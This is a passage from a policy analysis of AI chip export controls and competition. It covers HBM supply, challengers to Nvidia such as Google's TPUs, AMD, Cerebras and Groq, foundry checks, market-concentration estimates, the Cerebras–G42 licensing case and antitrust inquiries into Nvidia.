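The origin of the memory in Chinese AI chips is the best early sign of whether export controls are failing, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part China lacks most. Investigators should buy chips from several production batches, since Huawei may use Chinese memory in some and smuggled memory in others. Chip prices are easier to follow but harder to interpret, because the worldwide memory shortage would have raised them even without export controls. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported in September 2026 that Chinese manufacturers had raised AI chip prices by up to 50 per cent in two months as memory became more expensive. A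 later fall could mean that the shortage had ended. A fall in Chinese chip prices but not in Nvidia's would be stronger evidence that the controls were failing.

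## What successful new chip designers would change

Huawei can weaken American controls because it is building a supply chain that BIS cannot license. A successful challenger from the United States or an allied country would still send its designs to TSMC or another foundry that uses American tools, and BIS could license its exports just as it licenses Nvidia's. But some controls also rely on there being few designers, and a successful challenger would make those less effective. Graphcore never sold enough chips to test this, but several other companies might in 2026.

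### The challengers of 2026

Google has made the biggest change. Outside customers used to get its TPUs mainly by renting them through Google Cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Google did not name the customers and expected to record most of the revenue in 2027 or later. In the third quarter Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent to $30.7 billion, and TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). That phrase is too vague to convert into a number of chips.

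Google rents out its TPUs, sells them directly to customers such as the AI company Anthropic for their data centres, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecast in August that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts' worth in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. At the power draw of an H100 server, 3.2 gigawatts would run about 2.5 million chips. The bank expects revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. Evercore ISI, another investment bank, expects $75 billion and $113 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). The forecasts are close, but Google had been selling TPUs this way for only a few months.

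Supply shortages could limit these sales. Analysts cut their estimate of 2026 TPU output from about 4 million to about 3 million because TSMC lacked packaging capacity, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026). They expect 5 million to 6 million in 2027. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also puts the company's own needs first, ranking AI research above existing products and cloud customers last.

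AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97 per cent in a year to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). This figure includes ordinary server processors, which also sold very well. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's AI chips over several years. Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Oracle also use AMD's server products, according to *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), and AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027.

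Cerebras, a Californian company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate from a silicon wafer and keeps the memory on the chip instead of buying HBM. It expects revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026), and has contracts for $26.1 billion of future work. A $20 billion agreement with OpenAI underpins that total, according to CNA's *Cerebras lifts annual sales forecast on strong AI-linked demand, shares surge* (2026). Microsoft and Oracle have also signed deals. But Cerebras is still small compared with Nvidia. In its prospectus, Cerebras (2026) claims to have deployed more than 100 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). If these are 16-bit operations, that equals about 100,000 H100s, or 3 per cent of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

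Groq, another Californian company, designed chips for running trained models. At the end of 2025 Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology for $20 billion and hired its chief executive and most of its engineers (The Spokesman-Review, 2026, *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*). *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion. Groq did not submit the deal for antitrust review. In September 2026 the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq, which still runs its own cloud business. But Groq has lost most of the people who could design its next chip, so Nvidia probably has one fewer serious challenger.

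These sales show that customers want alternatives, but they don't show that Nvidia is losing its position. The computing power of all AI chips sold grows by about 150 per cent a year, so the computing power a designer sells has to grow as fast for it to keep its share. AMD's share may rise above its current 5 per cent, because its AI business should grow faster than the company as a whole and computing power rises faster than revenue as chips improve. Google's share has probably not changed much since late 2025.

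### How the controls would fare in four cases

The table applies the current controls to four kinds of challenger. The entries on export limits and foundry checks follow mostly from the rules, but those on mechanisms inside chips are inferences, because no law yet requires such mechanisms.

| Challenger | Export limits | Foundry checks | Mechanisms inside chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New designer using TSMC and HBM, such as Google | Still apply, but BIS has more sellers to watch | Still work, but BIS has more designers to approve | Cover less of the market unless the new designer adopts them |
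| Designer using an older process and no HBM, as Groq did | Apply if the chip exceeds the performance limits; controls on HBM have no effect | Weaker: more foundries can make the chip, and it may pass the transistor count | Possible, but each unusual design needs its own version |
| Second advanced foundry in an allied country | Still apply while the foundry uses American tools | Apply to both foundries, but a refused customer can try the other | Little change, because the designer decides what to build in |
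| Designer outside allied jurisdiction | Apply to chips from TSMC or Samsung; hard to enforce on chips from a Chinese foundry | TSMC or Samsung usually needs a licence; a Chinese foundry can ignore the check | Only as a condition of a licence |

#### A designer using TSMC and HBM

A TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's computing power, so its TPP is about 36,000. That is far above the export limits, and about 330 TPUv7s would exceed the November 2026 threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Officials can still count the dies at TSMC and the memory at the three companies that make it.

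The main change is who holds the chips. When Google rents out a TPU in its own data centre, it can see who the customer is and cut off access. A customer who owns the TPU can move it, resell it or rent it to someone else, so for the TPUs it sells, Google needs the serial number records and post-delivery inspections that governments already expect from Nvidia.

TPUs may be harder to smuggle profitably than Nvidia's GPUs. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, describes a TPU system as a combination of hardware, system software and compilers. A smuggler could find many Chinese data centres able to run Nvidia servers, but few able to run TPUs without Google's help. This is an inference. The best-known smuggling cases involve Nvidia chips, but that may simply reflect how few TPUs have been for sale.

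#### A designer using neither HBM nor the newest process

Groq's first chip used a 14-nanometre process at GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, and had 230 megabytes of memory on the die. By Groq's published figures, it performed 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 and, on a die of 725 square millimetres, a performance density of 8.3. The chip would therefore need an export licence for China, although the process was already several years old when Groq used it.

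The foundry check is less reliable here. The presumption covers 14-nanometre dies, but Groq's chip has only about 27 billion transistors, so a foundry or an approved packaging company could remove the presumption by attesting that the chip was below the limit of 30 billion. Groq had no reason to hide what it was making, but a front company in a country where attestation is still allowed could order a similar die and lie about its speed. BIS could close this gap by lowering the transistor limit for large dies that consist mostly of arithmetic units and memory, although the foundry would then have to inspect the layout.

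Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC can also make chips of this generation, so a refused customer has more places to go. Counting HBM would miss these chips. It would also miss Cerebras's chips, but Cerebras uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process and has no other source of wafers, according to PolicyRisk's *What Cerebras Systems Inc. told the SEC could break it*. A foundry check would therefore still cover Cerebras.

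A chip without HBM can hold very little of a model. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes. It fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, but would need more than 300 of Groq's chips. Groq's design can generate answers quickly but is poorly suited to training large models. It would therefore mainly weaken controls on the use of finished models, where concentration already gives governments less power.

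#### A second advanced foundry in an allied country

Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, which is backed by the Japanese government, are the most likely alternatives to TSMC. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas. Intel began volume production on its most advanced process in Arizona later that year, and Rapidus planned to start volume production in 2027. A signed contract or a working process does not prove that a foundry can make large AI dies at a competitive yield.

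All three companies use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers chips they make abroad. Ordinary export rules cover chips they make in the United States. The January 2025 foundry rule applies to them as it does to TSMC.

A customer refused by TSMC could go to Samsung, which may not know about the refusal. A foundry trying to take business from TSMC also has a reason to check customers less carefully. There is no public evidence that Samsung, Intel or Rapidus has relaxed its checks to win AI orders. BIS could require foundries to report any orders for large dies that they refuse, and then warn the other foundries.

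#### A designer outside allied jurisdiction

If a company in Abu Dhabi designed a competitive AI chip and TSMC made it, TSMC would need a licence, because the United Arab Emirates is in Country Group D:4, which rules out attestation. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the chips report their location.

If SMIC made the chip instead, BIS could do little except restrict SMIC's access to chipmaking machines, as it does in Huawei's case. A Chinese foundry with spare capacity for foreign designers would therefore weaken the controls more than the new designer would. Such spare capacity seems unlikely soon, because Huawei cannot get enough chips for its Chinese customers.

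### Four designers and one main foundry

Suppose the challengers succeed and four designers end up with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the computing power sold, while a second foundry wins 5 per cent of production.

| Layer | Shares in per cent | Squares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, end of 2025 | 65.5, 21.6, 5.0, 4.9 and 2.9 | 4,290 + 467 + 25 + 24 + 8 | 4,814 |
| Chip design, if challengers succeed | 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 |
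| Advanced fabrication, with a second foundry | 95 and 5 | 9,025 + 25 | 9,050 |

The concentration index for chip design would fall by more than a third, but the market would still count as highly concentrated. BIS could reach every designer by talking to four companies. The foundry layer would hardly change, and a check at the largest foundry would cover 95 per cent of new compute regardless of how buyers split their orders among designers.

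But the second foundry matters more than you would expect from its 25 points. At 2025 volumes, its 5 per cent of new compute is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 25 clusters of 20,000 chips. A prohibited buyer that got a tenth of that output could build two such clusters.

The index also doesn't depend on where companies are. It would be 3,000 whether the designer with 10 per cent was in California or Shenzhen, although BIS could directly license only the Californian company's exports. A TPU also counts the same whether Google keeps it or sells it, so Google's move into outside sales could create thousands of new places to inspect without changing the index.

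How much compute a control mechanism built into chips covers depends on the market share of the designers that adopt it. If installed compute doubles every year, a mechanism in every new chip from a designer with 40 per cent of sales would cover 35 per cent of installed compute after three years, compared with 61 per cent for a designer with 70 per cent of sales. If designers with 30 and 20 per cent of sales joined the one with 40 per cent, coverage would rise to 79 per cent. The remaining designer would still sell 10 per cent of new compute, or a million H100-equivalents a year at 2025 volumes, and buyers trying to avoid the mechanism would go to that designer first.

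### How licensing treated Cerebras and G42

Cerebras's business in the United Arab Emirates is an example of how export licensing affects a smaller vendor. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, accounted for 85 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in 2024 and 24 per cent in 2025. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Cerebras treats as related to G42, accounted for another 62 per cent in 2025. The two customers paid about $440 million of Cerebras's $510 million in revenue that year. Not all of these sales needed an export licence, because G42 has installed some Cerebras systems in the United States.

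G42 also invested in Cerebras. An affiliate bought 1 per cent of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to Semafor, and G42 later agreed to buy another $335 million of shares, according to NBC Miami. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that reviews such purchases, investigated. Officials worried that G42's ties to Chinese technology companies could give Beijing access to advanced chips, EnterpriseAM reports. Cerebras made G42's shares non-voting and announced on 31 March 2025 that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

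The committee's approval covered only the investment and did not extend to exports. In October 2025, according to Semafor, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, was still frustrated that the government had not settled its export rules for customers such as G42. G42 later gave up its stake but remained a customer, and Cerebras planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing equipment in Abu Dhabi. Not counting the power needed for cooling, 40 megawatts could run about 31,000 H100s.

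Cerebras already had a licence to export its CS-2 system to the UAE when it first filed to go public in 2024, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. By 2026 it had licences for the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4, according to *Risk Factors* (2026), a chapter of its prospectus. The licences require both Cerebras and its customers to meet strict security and compliance conditions. BIS may revoke a licence if either breaks them, even after Cerebras has built the systems.

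Cerebras warns in the same chapter that licensing may benefit competitors with "more presence and influence with the government". A prospectus has to list possible problems, so the warning is weak evidence that BIS has treated Cerebras unfairly. BIS even licensed a system that Cerebras had not yet released. But Nvidia announced that it would get licences for the H20 days after Jensen Huang met President Trump, and few small companies have such access. BIS could help settle whether licensing favours influential companies by publishing how long it takes to decide applications from large and small vendors.

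There is better evidence that BIS has more power over a small vendor. Losing its Emirati customers in 2025 would have cost Cerebras most of its revenue, while Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge after the H20 restriction equalled only about 4 per cent of its revenue from computing products in the previous fiscal year. A small vendor therefore has good reason to follow its licence conditions, but it can also less easily afford to turn away a doubtful customer. BIS's power over Cerebras will shrink if the OpenAI agreement brings in the revenue Cerebras expects.

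### The costs of dealing with more vendors

Each vendor has its own chip designs, firmware and signing keys, so auditors would have to examine each one separately. They would also have to keep up with new products. Google alone released two TPU models in April 2026. If each vendor's mechanism has a chance q of containing a flaw that smugglers can exploit, and the flaws are independent, then for k vendors:

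chance that at least one mechanism has a flaw = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each of four vendors has an independent 20 per cent chance of shipping a flawed security mechanism, the chance that at least one mechanism is flawed is 59 per cent, but the chance that all four are flawed is only 0.16 per cent. Adding vendors therefore makes it less likely that every mechanism fails at once, but more likely that a smuggler can find a weak product. If all four vendors bought the same security circuit from one supplier, auditors would have less work, but a single flaw could again affect every chip.

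BIS also has to decide which designers foundries may trust. New allied designers will add to this work, and if BIS falls behind, it could delay honest challengers while Nvidia's orders continue.

Vendors would find it easier to agree on what a mechanism must prove than on a single circuit design. For a location check, a regulator could specify the random number a landmark sends, the format of the signed answer and the time allowed. Each vendor could then build the check in its own way, and an independent laboratory could test the result. Competing companies agreed on the UCIe chiplet standard, but they wanted their products to work together. They have less reason to agree on a function that their customers may dislike.

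A fixed cost is also a greater burden for a small vendor. If developing a location check cost $20 million, that would equal about 2 per cent of Cerebras's expected revenue for 2026, but only 0.02 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its fiscal year to January 2025. A government could pay for a shared, public design so that the requirement did not drive out the challengers.

Some buyers may choose a vendor because it checks customers less strictly. Cerebras warns that licensing may have a similar effect, with customers turning to suppliers, such as Chinese, European and Israeli ones, that can get a licence more easily or whose products do not need one. There is no public evidence yet that AMD, Google or Cerebras has won an order by offering weaker checks than Nvidia.

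A buyer who dislikes Nvidia's checks now has few other places to go. Google keeps most of its TPUs. Cerebras does not have enough capacity for everything OpenAI wants, and its agreement with OpenAI forbids it to sell certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors. More chip designers would therefore not necessarily make more chips available to a buyer Nvidia has refused. This lack of alternatives makes Nvidia's checks harder to avoid, but it depends on the chip shortage and on private contracts, and could disappear when supply catches up.

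More vendors could also make penalties more credible. If Nvidia supplied 40 per cent of new compute instead of two-thirds, BIS could suspend some of the company's export licences with less fear of disrupting data centres in friendly countries. Customers would still need time to adapt their software, and TSMC could not immediately reassign Nvidia's manufacturing capacity to its rivals, so the threat would work best if they already had chips to deliver.

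The government should apply the same requirements to all vendors from the same date, so that none can compete by offering weaker checks. The Chip Security Act would partly do this by covering advanced chips from any American vendor. Meanwhile, BIS can track how cloud companies outside the United States respond when Nvidia requires them to use its tracking software. If the companies that refuse buy from AMD or Google instead, BIS should ask those vendors what checks they made.

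## Competition policy and controls that rely on few suppliers

More chip vendors would give buyers more choice and probably lower prices, but export officials would have more companies to monitor, and buyers refused by one vendor would have more others to try. Some researchers therefore want governments to keep parts of the industry concentrated, although competition authorities would normally treat that concentration as a problem.

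### The argument for preserving concentration

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". His argument has four steps:

1. Governments may one day decide that further AI development is too dangerous. They need not believe this now to want the option of stopping it.
2. To stop it, they would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure that new chips went nowhere else.
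3. Following new chips is much easier while a few factories make nearly all of them.
4. Once chipmaking has spread, governments would find it hard to reverse, and nobody knows how much spread would be too much. They should therefore act early.

Barnett concludes that governments should restrict exports of chipmaking machines so that fewer countries can make advanced chips. At a minimum, he would allow exports of the machines only to places likely to cooperate with later inspections. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer those buyers towards cloud companies.

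The argument depends heavily on the first step. Barnett accepts that a government satisfied with legal liability or company reports would need much less monitoring. His case for concentration also concerns factories, memory and lithography machines, and it does not require Nvidia to keep its share of chip design.

Barnett describes the present costs of his proposals as relatively small, but he does not count what buyers pay when sellers face little competition. A simple formula gives an idea of the amount:

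price = cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

At a margin of 70 per cent, a $25,000 chip costs $7,500 to supply. If competition cut the margin to 50 per cent, the price would fall to $15,000, and $10 billion would buy about 667,000 chips instead of 400,000. Buyers would gain and governments would have more chips to track, but not during a shortage, when TSMC and the memory makers could not supply the extra chips.

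### What concentration costs everyone else

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, sees concentration mainly as a source of private power. In a report for the institute, Vipra and Myers West argue that concentration lets dominant companies overcharge consumers and small businesses, creates single points of failure, and gives those companies more political influence.

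Vipra and Myers West's best evidence concerns access to compute. A start-up that wants to train a model usually needs credits or a contract from a large cloud company, which may sell competing AI services. Google claimed in 2023 that 70 per cent of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, though Vipra and Myers West treat the figure with caution. They also cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which reported that some companies had spent more than 80 per cent of their capital on compute.

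Concentration may also affect research. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Large models suit the data centres that cloud companies have already built, so those companies have a reason to favour these models over methods that need less compute.

*Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, analyses three ways in which a powerful supplier could keep competitors out of AI. The supplier could refuse to sell to them, require customers to buy only from it, or make customers take a second product along with the one they want. The article warns that the winners in AI may then be the companies that already dominate the markets around it, rather than the most innovative ones.

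Vipra and Myers West show that small companies depend on a few suppliers, but this alone does not prove that the suppliers overcharge, because scarcity would have raised prices in 2023 even with several equal sellers. Their point about political influence is harder to dismiss, given Nvidia's record of lobbying against export rules. Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he expects the companies to lobby against limits. Steering small buyers towards a few cloud companies would strengthen some of the businesses he is worried about. He can answer that he considers the companies' influence easier for a government to reverse than the spread of chipmaking.

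### An early attempt to treat both subjects together

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua considered compute and competition law together in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), two months before the first broad American controls on AI chips. They divided the subject into the four main areas of competition law:

| Area | What it is meant to prevent | Example from the compute industry |
|---|---|---|
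| Merger control | Deals that reduce competition | Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm |
| Abuse of dominance | A powerful company using its position to exclude rivals | An American inquiry into Amazon's cloud business |
| Agreements between competitors | Companies jointly raising prices or keeping out newcomers | A badly designed agreement on security features in chips |
| State aid | Governments unfairly favouring certain companies | Subsidies under the European Chips Act |

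*Compute and Antitrust* argues that competition authorities can deal with compute more easily than data or talent, for much the same reasons that compute is attractive for governance. Officials can count it, find it and transfer it. A later version (Belfield, 2023) gives the example of splitting a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres. Engineers might resign if an authority tried to divide them up.

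The later version also explains why regulators opposed Nvidia's purchase of Arm. They feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade its competitors' access to Arm's designs, and that those competitors might stop sharing confidential plans with Arm once a rival owned it. Nvidia offered to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found the offer inadequate, American and British authorities also objected, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase. This kept an important supplier open to new chip designers without weakening any control on where chips go.

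The market shares in the 2022 article also depend heavily on how the market is defined. The article gives Intel 62 per cent of GPUs, Nvidia 20 per cent and AMD 18 per cent. These figures include the graphics circuits in ordinary PC processors, so Nvidia looks like a minor supplier. Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips at the time were above 80 per cent. Belfield and Hua also say little about security controls that work better with fewer suppliers. The 2023 version mentions the new American export controls only to say that they had raised barriers to entry further.

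### The inquiries into Nvidia

| Authority | What officials are examining | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Sales practices, acquisitions, investments and pressure on customers | Investigation continuing in late 2026, no lawsuit |
| European Commission | Nvidia's position in GPUs, as part of a wider look at AI | No formal case in March 2026 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's role in AI chips, its prices and the shortage | Still watching the market in March 2026 |
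| China's State Administration for Market Regulation | Conditions attached to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, no final decision |

The American investigation began under President Biden. In September 2024 Justice Department officials were looking into claims that Nvidia delayed orders for customers who also used other companies' AI chips, and made cloud companies buy its networking equipment along with its GPUs. They were also asking whether it charged more for that equipment if a customer chose a rival's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*. Nvidia denied the allegations and said it had received no subpoena, but confirmed that the department had asked it for information.

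The investigation has continued under President Trump, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Officials have asked whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They have examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software distributes work among chips. They are also asking whether its planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would let Nvidia use a main distribution point for those models against rivals. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and noted that the investigation might end without action.

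The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* reports that the Justice Department's separate inquiry into the deal could end in a fine, but probably not in an order to undo it. Even a finding against Nvidia would therefore do little to restore Groq as a competitor. In November 2026 Semafor reported an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia, but NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* notes that Semafor did not say what the investigation covered. The investigation may be the one that began under Biden.

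The European Commission began informally collecting views on possible abuses in 2023, and French officials asked companies about Nvidia's prices, according to Euro2day's *Στο αντιμονοπωλιακό μικροσκόπιο της ΕΕ η Nvidia*. French officials raided a graphics-card company that September. The Wall Street Journal identified it as Nvidia, but the French authority did not confirm this. In March 2026 the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said her staff were examining the whole AI industry, from energy and cloud services to finished applications (Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*). A formal European case could lead Nvidia to change its business practices and pay a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

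The American allegations also matter for export controls, because both concern Nvidia's power to decide who gets scarce chips. BIS wants Nvidia to turn away customers who might divert chips, while competition officials want to know if it turns away customers who buy from AMD. These refusals can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, so Nvidia could cite security concerns as an excuse for turning away AMD's customers. BIS could require large sellers to record the reason for each security refusal when they make it, and let competition officials read the records.

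### A merger condition as a trade weapon

China's case stems from Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the Israeli networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion. Mellanox's technology connects thousands of processors so they can work together. China approved the purchase on seven conditions, two of them confidential, according to Reuters' *Selon un député, Nvidia a accepté de conserver ses technologies clés*. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with those of competitors. Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* reports that Nvidia also had to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving them itself.

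The public conditions were reasonable protections for competitors, but American export controls later barred Nvidia from selling its best products to China. In December 2024, days after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and many Chinese toolmakers, China opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions. Nine months later, around the time of trade talks with the United States in Madrid, the regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law, but did not explain how. China had just opened two other inquiries, one into the pricing of American chips and the other into American restrictions, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

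Nvidia has since told investors that the finding concerns its compliance with US export controls. If so, Nvidia could not have obeyed both governments. The timing suggests that China is using the case as leverage, and the threat lasts as long as the case stays open. However, the conditions are older than the export controls on AI chips, and American officials also suspect Nvidia of using its networking products against rivals.

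In December 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said Nvidia had also promised in 2020 not to move critical technology to the United States. He cited closed testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, but did not name the technology or say whether the promise was still in force. Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the confidential conditions. Jensen Huang told senators it was "a non-public agreement" and that he had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, according to *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026).

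Belfield explains why a buyer might accept such terms. One large country can stop a worldwide merger by refusing to approve it, or by reviewing it for so long that the contract's deadline passes. A chip designer that grows by acquisition may therefore owe commitments to a government to which the United States is trying to deny compute. BIS could require approved designers to disclose any such commitments in confidence.

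### How security rules affect new companies

Designer lists, attestations and licences help established companies simply because BIS already knows them. A foundry can accept an approved designer's statement about a chip, while a newcomer may have to assemble ownership records, hire export lawyers and wait. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. If a licence arrives t years late:

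share of the price lost = 1 − 0.7ᵗ

A six-month delay costs about 16 per cent of sales revenue. A start-up that had expected a profit of $20 on each $100 of sales would be left with less than $4, and would have to pay its staff in the meantime. Nvidia could sell other products while it waited.

Small details in a rule can also burden newcomers more than established firms. In its comments on the January 2025 foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors from the 30 billion limit. These do no computing and only help the foundry process the wafer evenly. An approved designer doesn't have to show that its chip is under the limit, but a designer that does could lose part of its allowance to dummy transistors.

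Only some of the association's proposals would help newcomers. It asked BIS to extend approved American companies' status to their wholly owned foreign subsidiaries, which would spare large companies some paperwork but do nothing for independent designers abroad. Its proposed exemption for test wafers would help start-ups more, because sharing a wafer makes a prototype affordable.

The November 2026 rule puts Israeli start-ups at a particular disadvantage because, as Holland & Knight notes, they cannot become "authorized". A French start-up that qualifies can have a controlled chip made while BIS considers its application for approval. An equivalent Israeli start-up has no such temporary status, so its foundry needs a licence unless BIS has already approved the start-up.

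Nvidia, an approved designer, has about 7,000 employees in Israel, according to testimony that Shalev quotes. Engineers who leave to start their own company in Israel lose the advantage of that approval. They could move the new company's headquarters to an eligible country or sell the company to an approved designer. A sale would satisfy BIS but could remove a future competitor. The rule is too new to tell whether companies will do either.

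### Subsidies for rival foundries

Governments can also pay for new suppliers. Verfassungsblog reports that the European Chips Act let state aid cover the funding gap of a chip factory for the first time:

funding gap = present value of costs − present value of expected income

If a factory costs €10 billion and its owner expects income worth €7 billion, the government may pay up to €3 billion. The aid must be necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The Commission therefore has to judge the company's own forecast, and a company can get more public money by making that forecast too pessimistic.

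In late 2024 the United States awarded Intel about $7.9 billion, TSMC $6.6 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion. Only the Intel and Samsung awards support competitors to TSMC. TSMC's award reduces dependence on Taiwan but does not add a foundry company. In August 2025 the government converted the rest of Intel's funding into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The government therefore owns part of one foundry company while one of its agencies, BIS, decides which customers a competing foundry may serve. BIS could reduce suspicion of favouritism by publishing how long it takes to decide licence applications for each foundry.

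Subsidised foundries in the United States, Europe or Japan are compatible with Barnett's minimum condition, because those governments would probably cooperate with inspections. A subsidy contract could require a new foundry to follow the same checks as TSMC and to repay the money if it deliberately ignores them. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and chip designers would gain a second supplier if the foundry's yields were competitive.

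### Combining competition with control

#### Checking chips at the foundry and letting designers compete

Barnett's argument does not depend on there being few chip designers, so a government could check chips at a few foundries and still encourage competition in design. Cloud companies and their customers would pay lower prices, Nvidia would lose some of its profit, and BIS and the foundries would have more designers to examine. The concentration index for chip design could fall by more than a third without much effect on the foundry checks.

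The main economic risk is that TSMC takes the profit Nvidia loses. If several designers compete for the same limited production, TSMC can charge each of them more, and buyers may see little change in price. A competition authority could require TSMC to offer comparable customers comparable terms, except when it refuses a customer for security reasons. Vipra and Myers West mention that governments have applied non-discrimination rules to monopolies over other essential infrastructure. But the United States also needs TSMC's help with export controls, and Taiwan depends heavily on the company, so neither government may want to confront it.

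This approach also makes on-chip mechanisms harder to organise, because each designer has to build its own. It still seems the best starting point, since it keeps the checks that already work and does not require a government to protect Nvidia.

#### A common standard for mechanisms inside chips

A common standard for location checks would save small vendors and auditors work, though vendors would still have to pay for testing. But Belfield and Hua warn that an agreement on hardware security can exclude newcomers if the existing companies write it badly. Those companies might base the standard on a patented circuit, charge a high fee for certification or set a deadline that only large companies can meet.

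Nvidia's tracking software could become the standard by default, because more cloud companies already have to use it. If AMD's customers had to report through Nvidia's servers, Nvidia would learn where its rival's chips were and perhaps who was buying them. Regulators similarly feared that Run:ai's software would make it difficult for a data centre to use other companies' GPUs.

A regulator or a neutral laboratory should therefore own the standard and receive the reports. Vendors of any size should be able to use the standard without paying royalties and have a say in changes to it. Nvidia would lose the advantage of controlling the system, so it might resist this arrangement even if it accepted location checks.

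#### Faster approval for small designers

BIS could give small designers provisional approval within, say, 60 days if they disclosed their owners, funding and customers. It would limit how much each could order until it had finished a full review. The expected loss to dishonest applicants would then be:

expected diversion = number of designers × share that are fronts × limit for each

If there are 50 designers, each limited to the equivalent of 2,000 H100s, and 4 per cent of them are fronts, the expected diversion is 4,000 H100-equivalents. A prohibited buyer would need ten successful fronts to build a cluster of 20,000. The limit would still let an honest start-up make prototypes and supply its first customers.

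The calculation fails if one buyer controls many applicants, so BIS would have to compare the applicants' owners, investors, addresses and designs. It would also need more staff, paid for by taxpayers or by fees that rise with a company's revenue. If BIS missed its deadline, the company should get only the limited allowance, because automatic full approval would reward confusing applications. Honest designers in Israel would gain most if BIS opened the scheme to them on the same terms.

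#### Limited antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation

Vendors could stop more diversion if they warned one another about suspicious buyers. Small vendors would gain from the warnings because they have fewer investigators. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can be an illegal boycott, and regular meetings give companies a chance to discuss prices or divide up the market. A wrongly accused customer could also lose every supplier at once.

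An exemption may not be necessary. Each company could report its concerns to BIS, which would check them and warn the others. BIS would then decide for all of them, so the companies would not have to agree on anything. In the United States, companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it.

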